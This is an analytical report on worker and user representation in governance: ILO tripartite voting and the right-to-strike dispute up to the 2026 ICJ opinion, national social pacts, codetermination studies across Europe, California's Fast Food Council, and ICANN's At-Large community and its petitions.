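Unions and business groups can vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO), while at most international organisations they can only observe. Every member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly International Labour Conference, and each of the four votes separately. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), since 1919 the ILO has adopted 192 conventions, which countries can ratify, and 209 non-binding recommendations.

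*‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) gives several reasons why governments shared power in 1919, including respect for the war dead, the unions' contribution to wartime production, and fear that the Russian revolution would spread. The last two fit what Selznick found at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which shared power mainly with groups that could cause it trouble. Workers cause trouble mostly by striking, so a dispute about strikes is also about why anyone should listen to the workers' delegates.

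### Who has the votes

A Governing Body of 56, made up of 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, runs the ILO between conferences. It sets the Conference's agenda, oversees the supervision of countries and elects the Director-General. In November 2026 it re-elected Gilbert Houngbo with 51 votes. Observador's *Houngbo reeleito para segundo mandato na OIT após retirada de Yolanda Díaz* (2026) reports that his rival, a Spanish minister, had withdrawn hours earlier, citing the unity of the trade union movement. Only five members didn't vote for Houngbo, so at least nine employers and nine workers did.

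If each group voted as a bloc, the governments would be one vote short of the 29 needed for a majority of all members. By the Shapley-Shubik method used earlier for a nine-seat board, they would have two thirds of the power, and employers and workers would have one sixth each. The governments could pass a measure with the support of either group, but employers and workers could not pass one without the governments because together they would have only half the votes.

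But governments don't vote as a bloc. They have different labour laws, compete for the same factories, and depend on unions and companies to different degrees at home. If all 28 vote independently while the employers and the workers each stay united, the employers' and workers' shares of the power each rise from 17% to about 26%, and the governments together keep a little under half. When employers and workers disagree, their votes cancel out, and whichever side persuades more governments wins.

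Conventions need two thirds of the votes at the Conference. Employers and workers each have a quarter of the delegates, so if everyone votes, either group can block a convention with the help of about one in six government delegates.

### The dispute about strikes

Convention 87, from 1948, protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations and to organise their activities, but it doesn't mention strikes. 158 countries have ratified it.

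Several ILO bodies check whether countries follow the conventions. The Committee of Experts, 20 independent specialists, studies governments' reports and comments on problems. The Committee on Standards, which has government, employer and worker members, then chooses some of these cases for public discussion at the Conference. The experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach Convention 87, and by 1992 they had concluded that the convention covers strikes. The Committee on Freedom of Association, where employers hold a third of the seats, came to the same view.

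The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group* (2023) traces the employers' first objection to 1953, earlier than many accounts suggest. It also records that in 1986 the East German government's delegate complained that the experts had read a right to strike into a text that didn't contain it. Employers began to make the same argument regularly in 1989.

They had a second complaint, which I think deserves more sympathy than it usually gets.

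The experts had developed detailed rules on strikes that governments, employers and workers had never voted to approve. Having a seat when a rule is written is worth less if someone else can extend the rule afterwards. The workers replied that nobody can supervise a convention without interpreting it, and that the International Court of Justice could correct the experts.

In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. They and the workers couldn't agree on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year, not even those unrelated to strikes. The committee has since resumed its work but has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87.

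The employers never had the votes to overturn the experts' interpretation, but they could make it much less useful because the committee needed their cooperation. The Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* points out that by objecting loudly and often, the employers could also claim that the ILO was divided, which weakened the decades-old interpretation.

The workers could also block proposals. In 2013 the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that their views were not binding and that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved them, and the workers' group opposed this. A joint statement in 2015 eased the conflict, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the statement left open whether the convention protects strikes.

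### How the dispute reached a court

The ILO's constitution sends disputes about the meaning of a convention to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2013, the employers relied on this to argue that only the court could interpret conventions authoritatively. But when the workers' group asked for a referral in July 2023, the employers opposed it because they preferred to negotiate a solution inside the ILO and use the court only as a last resort.

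The two sides first argued over the agenda. The employers insisted that a tripartite screening group had to consider the request before it could go on the agenda, and proposed a broader discussion the following March. The ILO's staff replied that the screening group couldn't block a procedure in the constitution. All 14 worker members then signed a request for a special meeting, which the chair must call if at least 12 of them ask. The Governing Body had held only three special meetings before, the last in 1970, and a chair had called each one voluntarily.

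This rule is a good defence against a method Arnstein described, in which officials let residents vote only on questions the officials have chosen. It protects both sides, and in September all 14 employers used it to request a meeting of their own, on a new protocol that would define the scope and limits of the right to strike.

The Governing Body voted for the referral on 10 November 2023 by 33 to 21, with two abstentions, according to CEBRI's *The Right to Strike*. HRKatha reports that 19 governments voted with the 14 workers. If all 14 employers voted against, as seems almost certain, only seven governments joined them. Tribune Online's *ILO refers dispute on right to strike to International Court of Justice* reports that the next day the Governing Body considered negotiating a new standard but didn't endorse the idea.

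In their July letter, the workers had asked that the court also decide whether the experts had the power to derive a right to strike and set out its limits. The resolution that passed omitted that question, and the court later declined to restore it.

One participant told the court that it shouldn't answer, because it would be settling a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The court replied that the Governing Body had used an option the ILO's constitution gives it. A majority at the ILO could therefore take the question to an outside court, and the employers could not veto this. That is probably the most important difference from the Kimberley Process, where any government can block a change indefinitely.

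The ILO needed an outside court because the employers gained from deadlock and so had little reason to compromise. While the argument continued, the Committee on Standards stayed silent on strikes, which suited them. Eleven years of talks after 2012 didn't change this.

### What the court decided

On 21 May 2026 the court held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It began with the text, which lets workers' organisations organise their activities to defend their members' interests. The court reasoned that workers strike for this purpose and that nothing in the convention excludes strikes.

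The court then looked at two UN human rights treaties. One of them explicitly protects the right to strike, and only four countries have joined Convention 87 without joining both treaties. The court found the records of the 1948 negotiations inconclusive, because the drafters had mostly discussed strikes by public officials. It also gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies.

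The dissenting judges had a reasonable case. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* quotes Judge Xue Hanqin, who called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Several countries had objected to the experts' reading for years, so it is hard to say that the parties shared an understanding. The human rights treaty also lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which could mean that the right to form unions doesn't include a right to strike.

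The opinion isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who may strike, when, or under what conditions. A government can accept that nurses have a right to strike and still require so much notice and so many staff on duty that a strike achieves nothing.

### What followed at the ILO

STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the international union confederation said it expected the ILO to resume full supervision of Convention 87, including on strikes. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), however, had already promised in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, published after the 2023 vote, to keep pushing for a negotiated answer at the Labour Conference whatever the court advised. The Governing Body was due to take up the court's opinion at its November 2026 session.

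Vogt, in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, thinks the court's deference to the supervisory bodies may matter more to the ILO than its ruling on the right to strike, because it supports the experts' authority to interpret conventions. Vogt works for an American labour rights group, but the point seems right, since employers will find it harder to dismiss the experts' comments as private opinion.

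But the opinion doesn't change how the Committee on Standards works. Employers and workers must still agree on which cases it discusses, so the employers could in principle repeat what they did in 2012, although they would look worse doing it now.

The effect on workers is even less certain. Wolters Kluwer cites the union confederation's finding that 131 countries, or 87% of those surveyed, restricted or banned strikes in 2025, the highest level since the survey began. That figure counts mild limits and total bans together, and the confederation is an interested party. But most countries have ratified Convention 87, so ratification hasn't been enough to prevent these restrictions.

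### National bargains

Some governments have made similar three-way bargains at home, usually called social pacts. Ireland's is one of the best known. In 1987 Irish unemployment was about 17%. The government, unions, employers and farmers' organisations agreed on a three-year programme that held pay rises to about 2.5% a year in return for promised income tax cuts. Six more agreements followed over the next two decades. By 2000 unemployment was about 4%.

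Ireland also benefited from American investment, European Union funds and a growing, well-educated workforce, but the economists Lucio Baccaro and Marco Simoni argued in 2007 that the pacts' pay agreements contributed too. Wages in the fast-growing foreign-owned factories rose roughly in line with wages in slower-growing domestic firms, so Irish labour became steadily cheaper for multinationals relative to what it produced. If that is right, workers in the most productive factories gave up some pay, and many unemployed people got jobs.

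Ireland also let community and voluntary groups, including an organisation of unemployed people, join the negotiations for its 1996 agreement. They could discuss social policy, but the government, unions and employers still settled pay among themselves. In 2003 some of the groups, including the National Women's Council, refused to endorse a new agreement and lost their places. They had little leverage because, unlike unions, they couldn't threaten to strike.

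### Do unions bargain for people without secure jobs?

The political scientist David Rueda argued in 2005 that workers' interests are often divided. He called people with secure jobs "insiders" and those who are unemployed or in insecure work "outsiders", a narrower use of these words than in the report so far. Strict dismissal rules protect people with permanent contracts but can make employers slower to hire. People with jobs pay taxes to fund the training and job placement that help the unemployed.

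Rueda expected social democratic parties to side with workers in secure jobs, who vote for them and belong to the unions. In 16 rich democracies from 1973 to 1995, he found that social democratic governments were associated with stronger job protection, but not with more spending on schemes that help people find work. If unions have the same priorities, their pacts with governments will tend to protect people who already have good jobs.

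Spain fits this argument well. In 1984 a Socialist government made temporary contracts much easier to use and left permanent employees' protections largely unchanged. By the early 1990s about a third of Spanish employees were on temporary contracts, and employers could dismiss them first in a recession.

The usual reply is that unions don't always behave this way. The economist Mancur Olson argued that an organisation covering most of a country's workers has reason to care about unemployment because its own members suffer much of the harm, while a small union can ignore the harm it does to everyone else. Members may also fear losing their own jobs, or have children who can't find permanent ones. Niccolo Durazzi, Timo Fleckenstein and Soohyun Christine Lee found in 2018 that unions in Italy and South Korea had moved towards defending workers in insecure jobs.

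Spain also partly supports the reply. In 1997 unions and employers agreed on a new kind of permanent contract, meant to help temporary workers, with lower compensation for unfair dismissal. Existing permanent employees kept their better terms. The unions did try to help temporary workers, then, but they asked little of their established members. The agreement didn't achieve much, as the share of workers on temporary contracts stayed around 30% for another decade.

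### Informal and home-based workers

More than half of the world's workers are in informal employment, without the legal protections that usually come with a job. Each government chooses its country's worker delegate to the ILO in agreement with the most representative workers' organisations, normally the big union confederations. Most informal workers don't belong to a union, so these delegates represent them only indirectly.

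Who counts as representative was disputed from the start. In 1922, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave its first advisory opinion on an ILO matter, the choice of the Dutch workers' delegate. The largest Dutch confederation complained that the government had chosen a candidate backed by three smaller ones. The court sided with the government because the three together had more members. Counting members this way helps smaller unions, but not people without a union.

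In India, the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA) organised street vendors and women who sewed or rolled cigarettes at home. When it tried to register as a union in 1972, officials objected that its members had no employer to bargain with. SEWA eventually registered, joined an international union federation and campaigned for an ILO convention on home work. The Conference adopted one in 1996, although the employers' group didn't support it.

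Little more than a dozen countries have ratified that convention, and India isn't one of them. SEWA and its allies persuaded the workers' group and then the Conference, but they couldn't make governments act. Even under a good law, a home worker who sews for several middlemen is hard to protect, because it may be unclear who owes her the minimum wage.

Domestic workers did better. They built an international network, and some of them joined their countries' union delegations in Geneva. In 2011 the Conference adopted a convention on domestic work by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions, and more than 30 countries have since ratified it. Here, too, the workers took part through the unions rather than a seat of their own. IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026) describes a newer ILO convention for people who find work through apps.

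Workers outside standard jobs can take part in the three-way structure, but they usually have to persuade a union to sponsor them first. Sponsorship gives them access to votes, which observers don't have. It also makes them depend on people whose interests may differ from theirs. A factory union, for example, may see home workers as cheap competition.

### California's Fast Food Council

California's Fast Food Council is a newer form of joint governance that covers a single industry. It has nine voting members: two from fast-food companies, two franchise owners, two fast-food workers, two advocates for workers and one member of the public, who chairs it. Two state officials attend without a vote, so the government's position is almost the reverse of its position at the ILO.

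If the four business members and the four on the workers' side each vote together, neither side has the five votes it needs, so the public member decides. By the Shapley-Shubik method, that member has a third of the power with a ninth of the votes. This is far more power than the consumer member of North Carolina's dental board ever had, because the insiders here are divided into two equal camps. But the governor appoints the public member, so a governor who favours one side can give that side the deciding vote.

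The council came out of a bargain between the industry and organised labour. A 2022 law had created a council with broader powers, and restaurant chains collected enough signatures to force a public vote on it. In 2023 they dropped the challenge, and the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one. The new law set a minimum wage of $20 an hour from April 2024 for chains with at least 60 locations nationwide, compared with the state's general minimum of $16. The council can raise the $20 each year by inflation or 3.5%, whichever is lower. It has to ask state agencies to make rules on other working conditions.

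Economists disagree about the effects of the $20 wage. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that it raised average pay by 8% to 9%, didn't reduce employment and increased prices by about 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 hamburger. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that fast-food employment fell by 2.7% compared with the rest of the country, or 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Their middle estimate is a loss of 18,000 jobs. Much of the disagreement is about which places and industries to compare with California when estimating what would have happened there without the law.

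The legislature set the $20 wage, so neither result shows how well the council works. But the numbers illustrate how Rueda's problem could arise on such a board. Suppose that pay rose by 8% and employment fell by 3.2%. Total wages would still be about 4.5% higher, so the workers' representatives could reasonably call the policy a success. People who would otherwise have been hired would lose out. Most of them would never know it, and none of the council's nine members is responsible for representing them.

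## Do workers' seats on company boards change outcomes?

California's council covers a whole industry, but many European laws give workers seats inside their own company. Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of the board's members, or to elect a works council that deals with matters such as working hours. Without it, employees are outsiders to the board's decisions, since a board can close their factory without asking them.

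The effects of workers' board seats are unusually easy to study because European laws have given seats to workers in some companies but not in very similar ones, depending on when a company was founded or how many people it employed. By contrast, researchers who compared American states to study utility advocates couldn't rule out that anger about bills had produced both the advocates and tougher regulators.

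### A third of the seats, or half

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them and often has to approve large investments. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones. But the chair there, who is generally a shareholder representative, breaks ties. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) calls this "quasi-parity". Coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees are the only ones where workers have half the seats and shareholders have no casting vote.

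If the shareholders' representatives vote together, they win whether workers hold a third or half of the seats. The number of worker seats matters when the shareholders' representatives disagree among themselves. On a board of 12, four worker representatives need three votes from the shareholders' side to reach a majority, while six need only one.

The best-known argument against codetermination comes from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. They predicted in 1979 that workers would use their control to turn a company's assets into income for themselves, and that investors would expect this and not invest. Suppose a machine costs €100 and will bring in €120. If workers can claim a quarter of the €120 once the machine is running, the owners get back only €90, so they don't buy it. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

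Supporters reply that workers face a hold-up problem too. An employee may spend years learning skills useful only at one company, in return for a vague promise of promotion that the company can later break. A seat on the board makes such promises more believable. Supporters also expect it to raise pay where employers have too much power over wages.

### The German reform of 1994

Until 1994, German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the supervisory board unless they had fewer than 500 employees and one family owned them outright. The conservative-liberal government wanted to end this requirement for companies with up to 500 employees, but the Social Democrats, who held a majority in the upper house, wanted to keep it. In a last-minute compromise, parliament ended it only for those incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies still have the seats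 and can't remove them by re-incorporating as a new stock corporation.

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared companies incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. The reform clearly changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats in those dating from before 1994 and 3.0% in younger ones. Founders don't seem to have delayed incorporating to avoid the seats.

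The seats had no detectable effect on pay. Jäger and colleagues estimated how much more each company paid than other companies would pay the same people. The estimated effect of worker representation on this premium ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, depending on the method, and none of these estimates is clearly different from zero. The main comparisons rule out an effect above about 4%. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar non-members.

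Workers with board seats also did not get a bigger share when their company did well. Among companies without worker seats, those that produced 10% more value per worker paid about 0.7% more, and the figure was nearly the same among companies with them.

The evidence doesn't support the hold-up prediction either. On the central estimates, companies with worker representatives had over 50% more buildings, equipment and other fixed capital per worker, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be close to zero. In a draft, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) wrote that the seats raise investment. In the final version, they wrote only that the seats do so "if anything", which fits the evidence better.

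Fewer than 7% of the younger stock corporations in the study ever reached 500 employees, so it provides little evidence about the large industrial companies for which German codetermination is famous. It also has no data on dividends, so it could miss some losses to shareholders.

### Norway

In Norway, workers can demand one board seat when their company has 30 employees, and at least two when it has more than 50. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed workers there from 2004 to 2014.

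At first sight, board seats seem to benefit workers. People who moved to a company with a worker on the board earned 4.3% more than former colleagues who moved to a company without one. People who left a company with a worker on the board for one without lost 3.4%. When a company's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by only 0.2% if it had worker representatives on its board, compared with 0.9% if it did not.

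But the seats probably didn't cause these advantages. The share of companies with a worker on the board jumps at 30 employees, but there is no matching jump in wages. Wages also didn't change noticeably after a company added its first worker representative. Companies with worker representatives tend to be larger and more unionised, and Blandhol and colleagues found that the advantages disappeared once they accounted for size and union membership. If they had looked only at people who changed jobs, they would have credited the seats with the benefits of working for a large, unionised company.

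The threshold tests a weak right, however, because a company with 30 employees has to accept only one worker on its board.

### Finland

Finland's 1991 law gave workers even weaker formal rights, but it seems to have achieved more. Workers in companies with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation and could negotiate its form with the company. If talks failed, they could claim 20% of the seats on either a board or a management group, whichever the company chose. Their representatives couldn't take part in decisions about wages, strikes or the appointment of managers.

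Most companies put the representatives on the management team, where fewer than 2% of them had a vote. The rest could only attend and speak, which makes them observers in the sense used earlier. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) quotes one representative as saying that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided".

Harju and colleagues compared companies that had just over 150 employees in 1988 with those that had just under 150, before and after the law. Productivity per worker rose by about 7% more in the companies with the new right, though the plausible range is 1% to 13%. The share of workers who lost their job and didn't go straight to another fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. Pay rose by roughly 2%, an estimate only marginally distinguishable from zero. Voluntary job changes, sick leave and profit margins didn't clearly change.

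One plausible explanation is that the representatives carried information between managers and staff. Finland was in a deep recession, with unemployment rising from 3.5% to about 16.5%, and workers may accept savings other than layoffs more readily if someone they trust has seen the accounts. A manager and a worker who both want to avoid layoffs can gain from talking even if only one of them can vote. Observers at the Kimberley Process, by contrast, were asking governments to accept limits on their own armies.

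The recession also makes the result less certain, because it may have hit larger and smaller companies differently. The estimates hold up when Harju and colleagues compare companies within the same industry. Still, the effect on layoffs might be smaller outside a recession.

### Whole countries

Comparing companies can miss effects on an entire economy. A company might avoid raising wages if its competitors don't, or a law might change what workers expect even in companies it doesn't cover. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer therefore studied ten reforms in European democracies between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, they built an artificial comparison country. For Finland's 1978 reform, this was a weighted mix of countries that had no such reform between 1968 and 1988 and whose economies had behaved like Finland's before the reform.

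A study of ten reforms found no clear effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity, investment, economic growth, inequality or strikes. Union membership may have held up better, but this appeared only after seven or eight years and could have other causes. With so few reforms, most of which extended rights that workers already had in some form, the method could easily miss a moderate effect.

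In the published version of their review, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) conclude that codetermination has "zero or small positive effects" on workers and firms, but they do not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. Jäger and Schoefer also co-wrote the German and Finnish studies, but a separate team found much the same in Norway.

### Why did the seats change so little?

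The review's first explanation is that the laws give workers little authority, and workers' representatives mostly agree. In a survey of 111 of them in Finland, fewer than 5% thought they could influence company strategy. Representatives elsewhere in Europe told researchers that managers decide strategy privately and present it to them afterwards, which is one of the ways insiders neutralised seats in earlier examples. Some German companies also appoint extra vice-chairs or move business to subcommittees that shareholders control. Representatives have more say over working conditions, but only 30% of those surveyed in Finland thought they could improve them.

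If workers' seats have little effect because they lack authority, seats with more authority should have larger effects. The evidence is suggestive but inconsistent. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that workers in German companies with quasi-parity earned 3.3% less than those in companies where workers had a third of the seats, but had better protection from layoffs in downturns. Jan Svejnar studied the introduction of full parity in 1951 and found wages 5% to 6% higher in iron and steel, but no effect in mining.

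Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that the stock market valued companies much less highly just above 2,000 employees, where quasi-parity begins. A loss that large should make companies try hard to stay below 2,000, but later studies found no sign that they do. Still, managers seem to view quasi-parity less favourably than weaker forms of codetermination. Among German companies where workers hold a third of the seats, 57% saw codetermination as an advantage and 19% as a disadvantage, compared with 34% and 38% under quasi-parity. Stronger seats therefore probably matter more, but it isn't clear whether workers use them mainly for pay or for security.

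A second explanation is that workers in these countries already had an informal voice. In a 2013 European survey, about 60% of managers in workplaces with formal representation said the representatives had been involved in the latest major decision. In workplaces without formal representation, just under 50% said workers had been involved directly. But managers used to dealing with elected representatives may have a stricter idea of what counts as involvement, so the real gap could be larger.

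France is a useful test because its unions and employers are much more hostile to each other than those in Germany or the Nordic countries. A 2015 law required companies with at least 1,000 employees in France to put one or two workers on their boards. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) compared companies just above and below that size, before and after the law. They found mostly no effect on wages and no harm to the companies. The share of workers on fixed-term contracts, about 5% before the law, fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most of their estimates. Fewer workers may also have left or lost their jobs, but only one of the six main estimates is statistically significant.

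So friendly labour relations can't fully explain the small effects. But the French evidence doesn't show what would happen where workers have no other voice, because large French companies already had works councils and usually unions.

The third explanation is that unions and wage agreements had already given workers most of what a board seat could. If so, seats should do more where such agreements are rarer. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining split German industries into a group where agreements covered 79.7% of workplaces on average and one where they covered 42.5%. The estimated effect of seats on pay was close to zero even in the group with lower coverage. In industries where works councils were common, the estimated effect was larger, at 3% to 4%, though still uncertain. This suggests that a seat may work better alongside other kinds of representation, because someone who sits on both the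 board and the works council can use on the council what they learn on the board.

Of the three explanations, lack of authority has the most support. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, also suspect that the design of the seats matters a lot, and warn against assuming that the results would carry over to the United States. Union agreements cover only about 6% of American private-sector workers, so a board seat there could do more because workers have few other ways to influence their employers, or less because few workers are organised to support it.

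### Were both sides wrong?

Workers' minority seats did not wreck companies, though opponents had predicted they would. None of the four national studies found that investment or productivity fell. Companies also don't seem to keep their workforce just under the size at which the seats become mandatory, which they would be expected to do if the seats were very costly. In one survey, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing mandatory worker representation on boards.

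Some employers do resist worker representation, though. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer report that when Harju and colleagues asked Finnish workers why they hadn't used their right to it, the most common answer was that the employer opposed it. The finding that giving workers a third of the seats is harmless also doesn't show that giving them half would be.

There is little sign that the seats have shifted pay and power towards workers, as supporters hoped they would. The results are more promising for job security, in Finland and France, and for how workers feel about their jobs. Those gains are worth having, but some of them may leave people outside the company worse off. The evidence on this is mixed. Some studies in Finland and Germany found that companies hired less when workers had representatives on the shop floor, which is the problem David Rueda described with unions and the unemployed,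 but another German study found faster job growth.

Some supporters also value the seats for their own sake, because they think people should have a say in decisions that govern their working lives. None of these studies tests that argument.

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras has proposed a much stronger form of worker representation, in which major company decisions would need approval from two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by workers. Workers would have a veto, and so would become insiders. No country has introduced this, and the closest example is the coal and steel companies with full parity.

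## What can internet users' representatives do at ICANN?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. It maintains the master list that tells computers where to find domain endings such as .org and .nl, decides which new endings may exist, and gives blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries. Its decisions affect most of the world's internet users. Employees can elect board members because a company knows who its employees are, but nobody has a list of internet users.

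It also signs contracts with registries, which run endings such as .com, and with registrars, which sell names to the public. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) bar it from regulating what websites publish. But its contracts can determine how much a registry may charge for a name, or what a registrar must do when criminals use one for phishing. Few of the people who buy names or receive phishing emails have any part in those contracts.

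### Who sits in ICANN

Five groups share most of the formal power over ICANN's board:

| Group | Whom it represents | Directors it nominates |
|---|---|---|
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) | Registries and registrars for endings such as .com, and their commercial and non-commercial customers | 2 |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) | Country registries, such as the one for .nl | 2 |
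| Address Supporting Organization (ASO) | Regional registries of numerical addresses | 2 |
| Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) | Governments | None, but it sends a non-voting liaison |
| At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users | 1 |

ICANN's president holds one of the board's 16 voting seats, and a nominating committee fills eight. ALAC picks five of the committee's 15 voting members, so it has more say over the board than its single director suggests. But the bylaws require that director, like all the others, to do what they think is best for ICANN, not for the group that nominated them.

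### From elected directors to an advisory committee

ICANN's founders planned to let internet users elect nine of its 19 directors. In 2000 ICANN held an online election for the first five, one from each region of the world. About 76,000 people activated a membership and 34,035 voted, including 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific but only 130 in Africa. European voters chose Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had often criticised ICANN.

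Auerbach soon asked to inspect ICANN's financial records. Managers wanted him to accept conditions first, so he sued, and in 2002 a California court ruled that he could see the records. The current bylaws let every director inspect and copy all of ICANN's records, though ICANN may set procedures to protect confidential ones.

By the time of the ruling, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, had proposed ending the elections. He argued that a worldwide online vote was unworkable and that ICANN needed more support from governments and businesses. The board adopted new bylaws later that year. Directors chosen by the nominating committee replaced the elected ones, the last of whom left in 2003, and users got ALAC. At first ALAC could only advise the board and send it a non-voting liaison. Users gained their one voting director in 2010.

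Lynn had reason to criticize the elections, since only about one in 10,000 of the people then online had voted, and a company or government could have signed up its own supporters. But the reform also removed the directors most willing to challenge ICANN's management, and it gave users no other way to choose a large part of the board.

### What ALAC can do by advising

ALAC's members comment on ICANN's plans, give the board formal advice and join the working groups that write policy. One of these groups is now drafting a policy on malicious domain names, which would require a registrar that finds one to check for others connected to it. Kathleen Scoggin, one of ALAC's negotiators, told colleagues at a meeting in Seville that "we've got a lot of what we want", according to the transcript, ICANN's *At-Large Leadership Wrap Up* (2026).

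Scoggin also complained that very few people in the user community had commented on the draft. She warned that without more help, the negotiators would have to decide for themselves what users want. Volunteers often face this problem. At the same meeting, a mentor reported that two of the eight sponsored participants assigned to the user community had been unable to take part, mainly because of trouble getting visas. An officer of the African users' organisation said it had made 18 statements on one topic over the years and sometimes got no reaction.

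Insiders can also use advice in ways that the adviser didn't intend. Several governments wanted ICANN to spend more on helping applicants who couldn't afford the fees for a new domain ending. According to ALAC's members, the board's chair, Tripti Sinha, cited ALAC's comments as opposition to the extra money. ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, said the committee had objected only to taking the money from the proceeds of earlier auctions, and wanted all supported applicants to get an 85% discount. ALAC planned to write to Sinha to correct this.

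### The powers of 2016

Until 2016 ICANN maintained the master list under a contract with the US government, which could have given the job to someone else. When the contract ended, ICANN needed a new check on its board, so it gave the five groups joint legal powers and named the groups the Empowered Community.

The groups can reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and changes to its ordinary bylaws. ICANN needs their approval to change its fundamental bylaws or sell substantially all of its assets. The groups can also remove directors, demand an independent review of a decision and take ICANN to court if it ignores their rights.

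Blocking an ordinary bylaw change takes several steps:

1. Within 21 days of the board's notice, someone persuades one of the five groups to adopt a petition.
2. Over the next seven days, that group finds at least one other group that supports it.
3. ICANN holds a public forum, usually within another 21 days.
4. The groups have 21 more days to support the petition, object to it or abstain. A group that doesn't answer counts as abstaining.

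The whole process takes about 70 days if each step takes the full time allowed. A petition against a budget must also be based on a significant issue that someone raised during ICANN's public comment period, so a group that notices a problem late may be unable to act on it.

The number of groups that must agree depends on the decision:

| Decision | Groups that must support it | Objections allowed |
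|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove every director except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |

Governments can't vote on a challenge to a board action if the board was acting on their formal consensus advice. The voting thresholds change to allow for this exception.

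According to the technology site BTW Media, a group can remove a director it nominated by a three-quarters majority under its internal rules. It needs help from other groups to remove one of the nominating committee's eight directors.

The later steps should be much harder than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other four groups has a 30% chance of supporting any petition from ALAC, independently of the rest. ALAC would find at least one supporter 76% of the time, but the three it needs to reject a budget only about 8% of the time. Yet ALAC has tried twice to find one supporter and failed both times.

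### The petition of 2025

The bylaws require a review of ICANN's accountability and transparency every five years. The third review ended in 2020. ICANN's board delayed the fourth by a year, then decided in May 2025 to delay it indefinitely and examine the whole system of reviews first (Murphy 2025, *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*). On 19 June ALAC asked the other groups to join it in making the board reconsider.

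None had done so when the deadline passed three weeks later. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) reports that no group had previously tried to use the joint powers against ICANN. The generic names group had prepared a motion declining to support ALAC, but it postponed the vote until August, when the result would no longer matter. Neither the governments nor the address registries seem to have announced a position.

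Reynoso (2025) gave the country registries' reasons on their behalf in *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*. They said that ICANN often started a new review before it had dealt with the results of the last one, and that the problem was getting worse. They wanted ICANN to reconsider the purpose, number and workload of all its reviews before it began another. Their own consultation drew only one comment, from someone who asked what each option would cost, according to a draft decision by the ccNSO (2025).

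In a letter that August, ALAC (2025) accepted the result but argued that a narrow accountability review would have been cheaper than the new process. It also reported that several people in the other groups agreed that ignoring the bylaws was a problem, but that many of them doubted the overdue review would solve it.

### The petition of 2026

A year later ICANN was still not holding reviews that its bylaws required. In May 2026 the board approved a new bylaw that would make the pause legal while the redesign continued.

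ALAC's *Empowered Community Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) asked the other groups to reject the bylaw change. ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, about nine years after the last one. It also complained that the other groups had dismissed its earlier petition "without explanation", a complaint that was unfair to the country registries. Zuck argued in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Zuck and Reynoso, 2026) that it might be better for ICANN to stay in breach of its bylaws than to change them in this way.

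The country registries refused again. *Feedback on ALAC's Rejection action petition* (Boswinkel, 2026) collected comments from their members. Jordan Carter, who sits on their council, sympathized with ALAC's argument in principle but pointed out that the country registries had started the push for the pause themselves. He wanted everyone to concentrate on finishing the redesign. Roelof Meijer of SIDN, which runs .nl, thought the pause spared overworked volunteers and staff, and that the new bylaw would remove a legal risk. He added that the five groups had "ample measures" to put things right if ICANN ever misused the bylaw.

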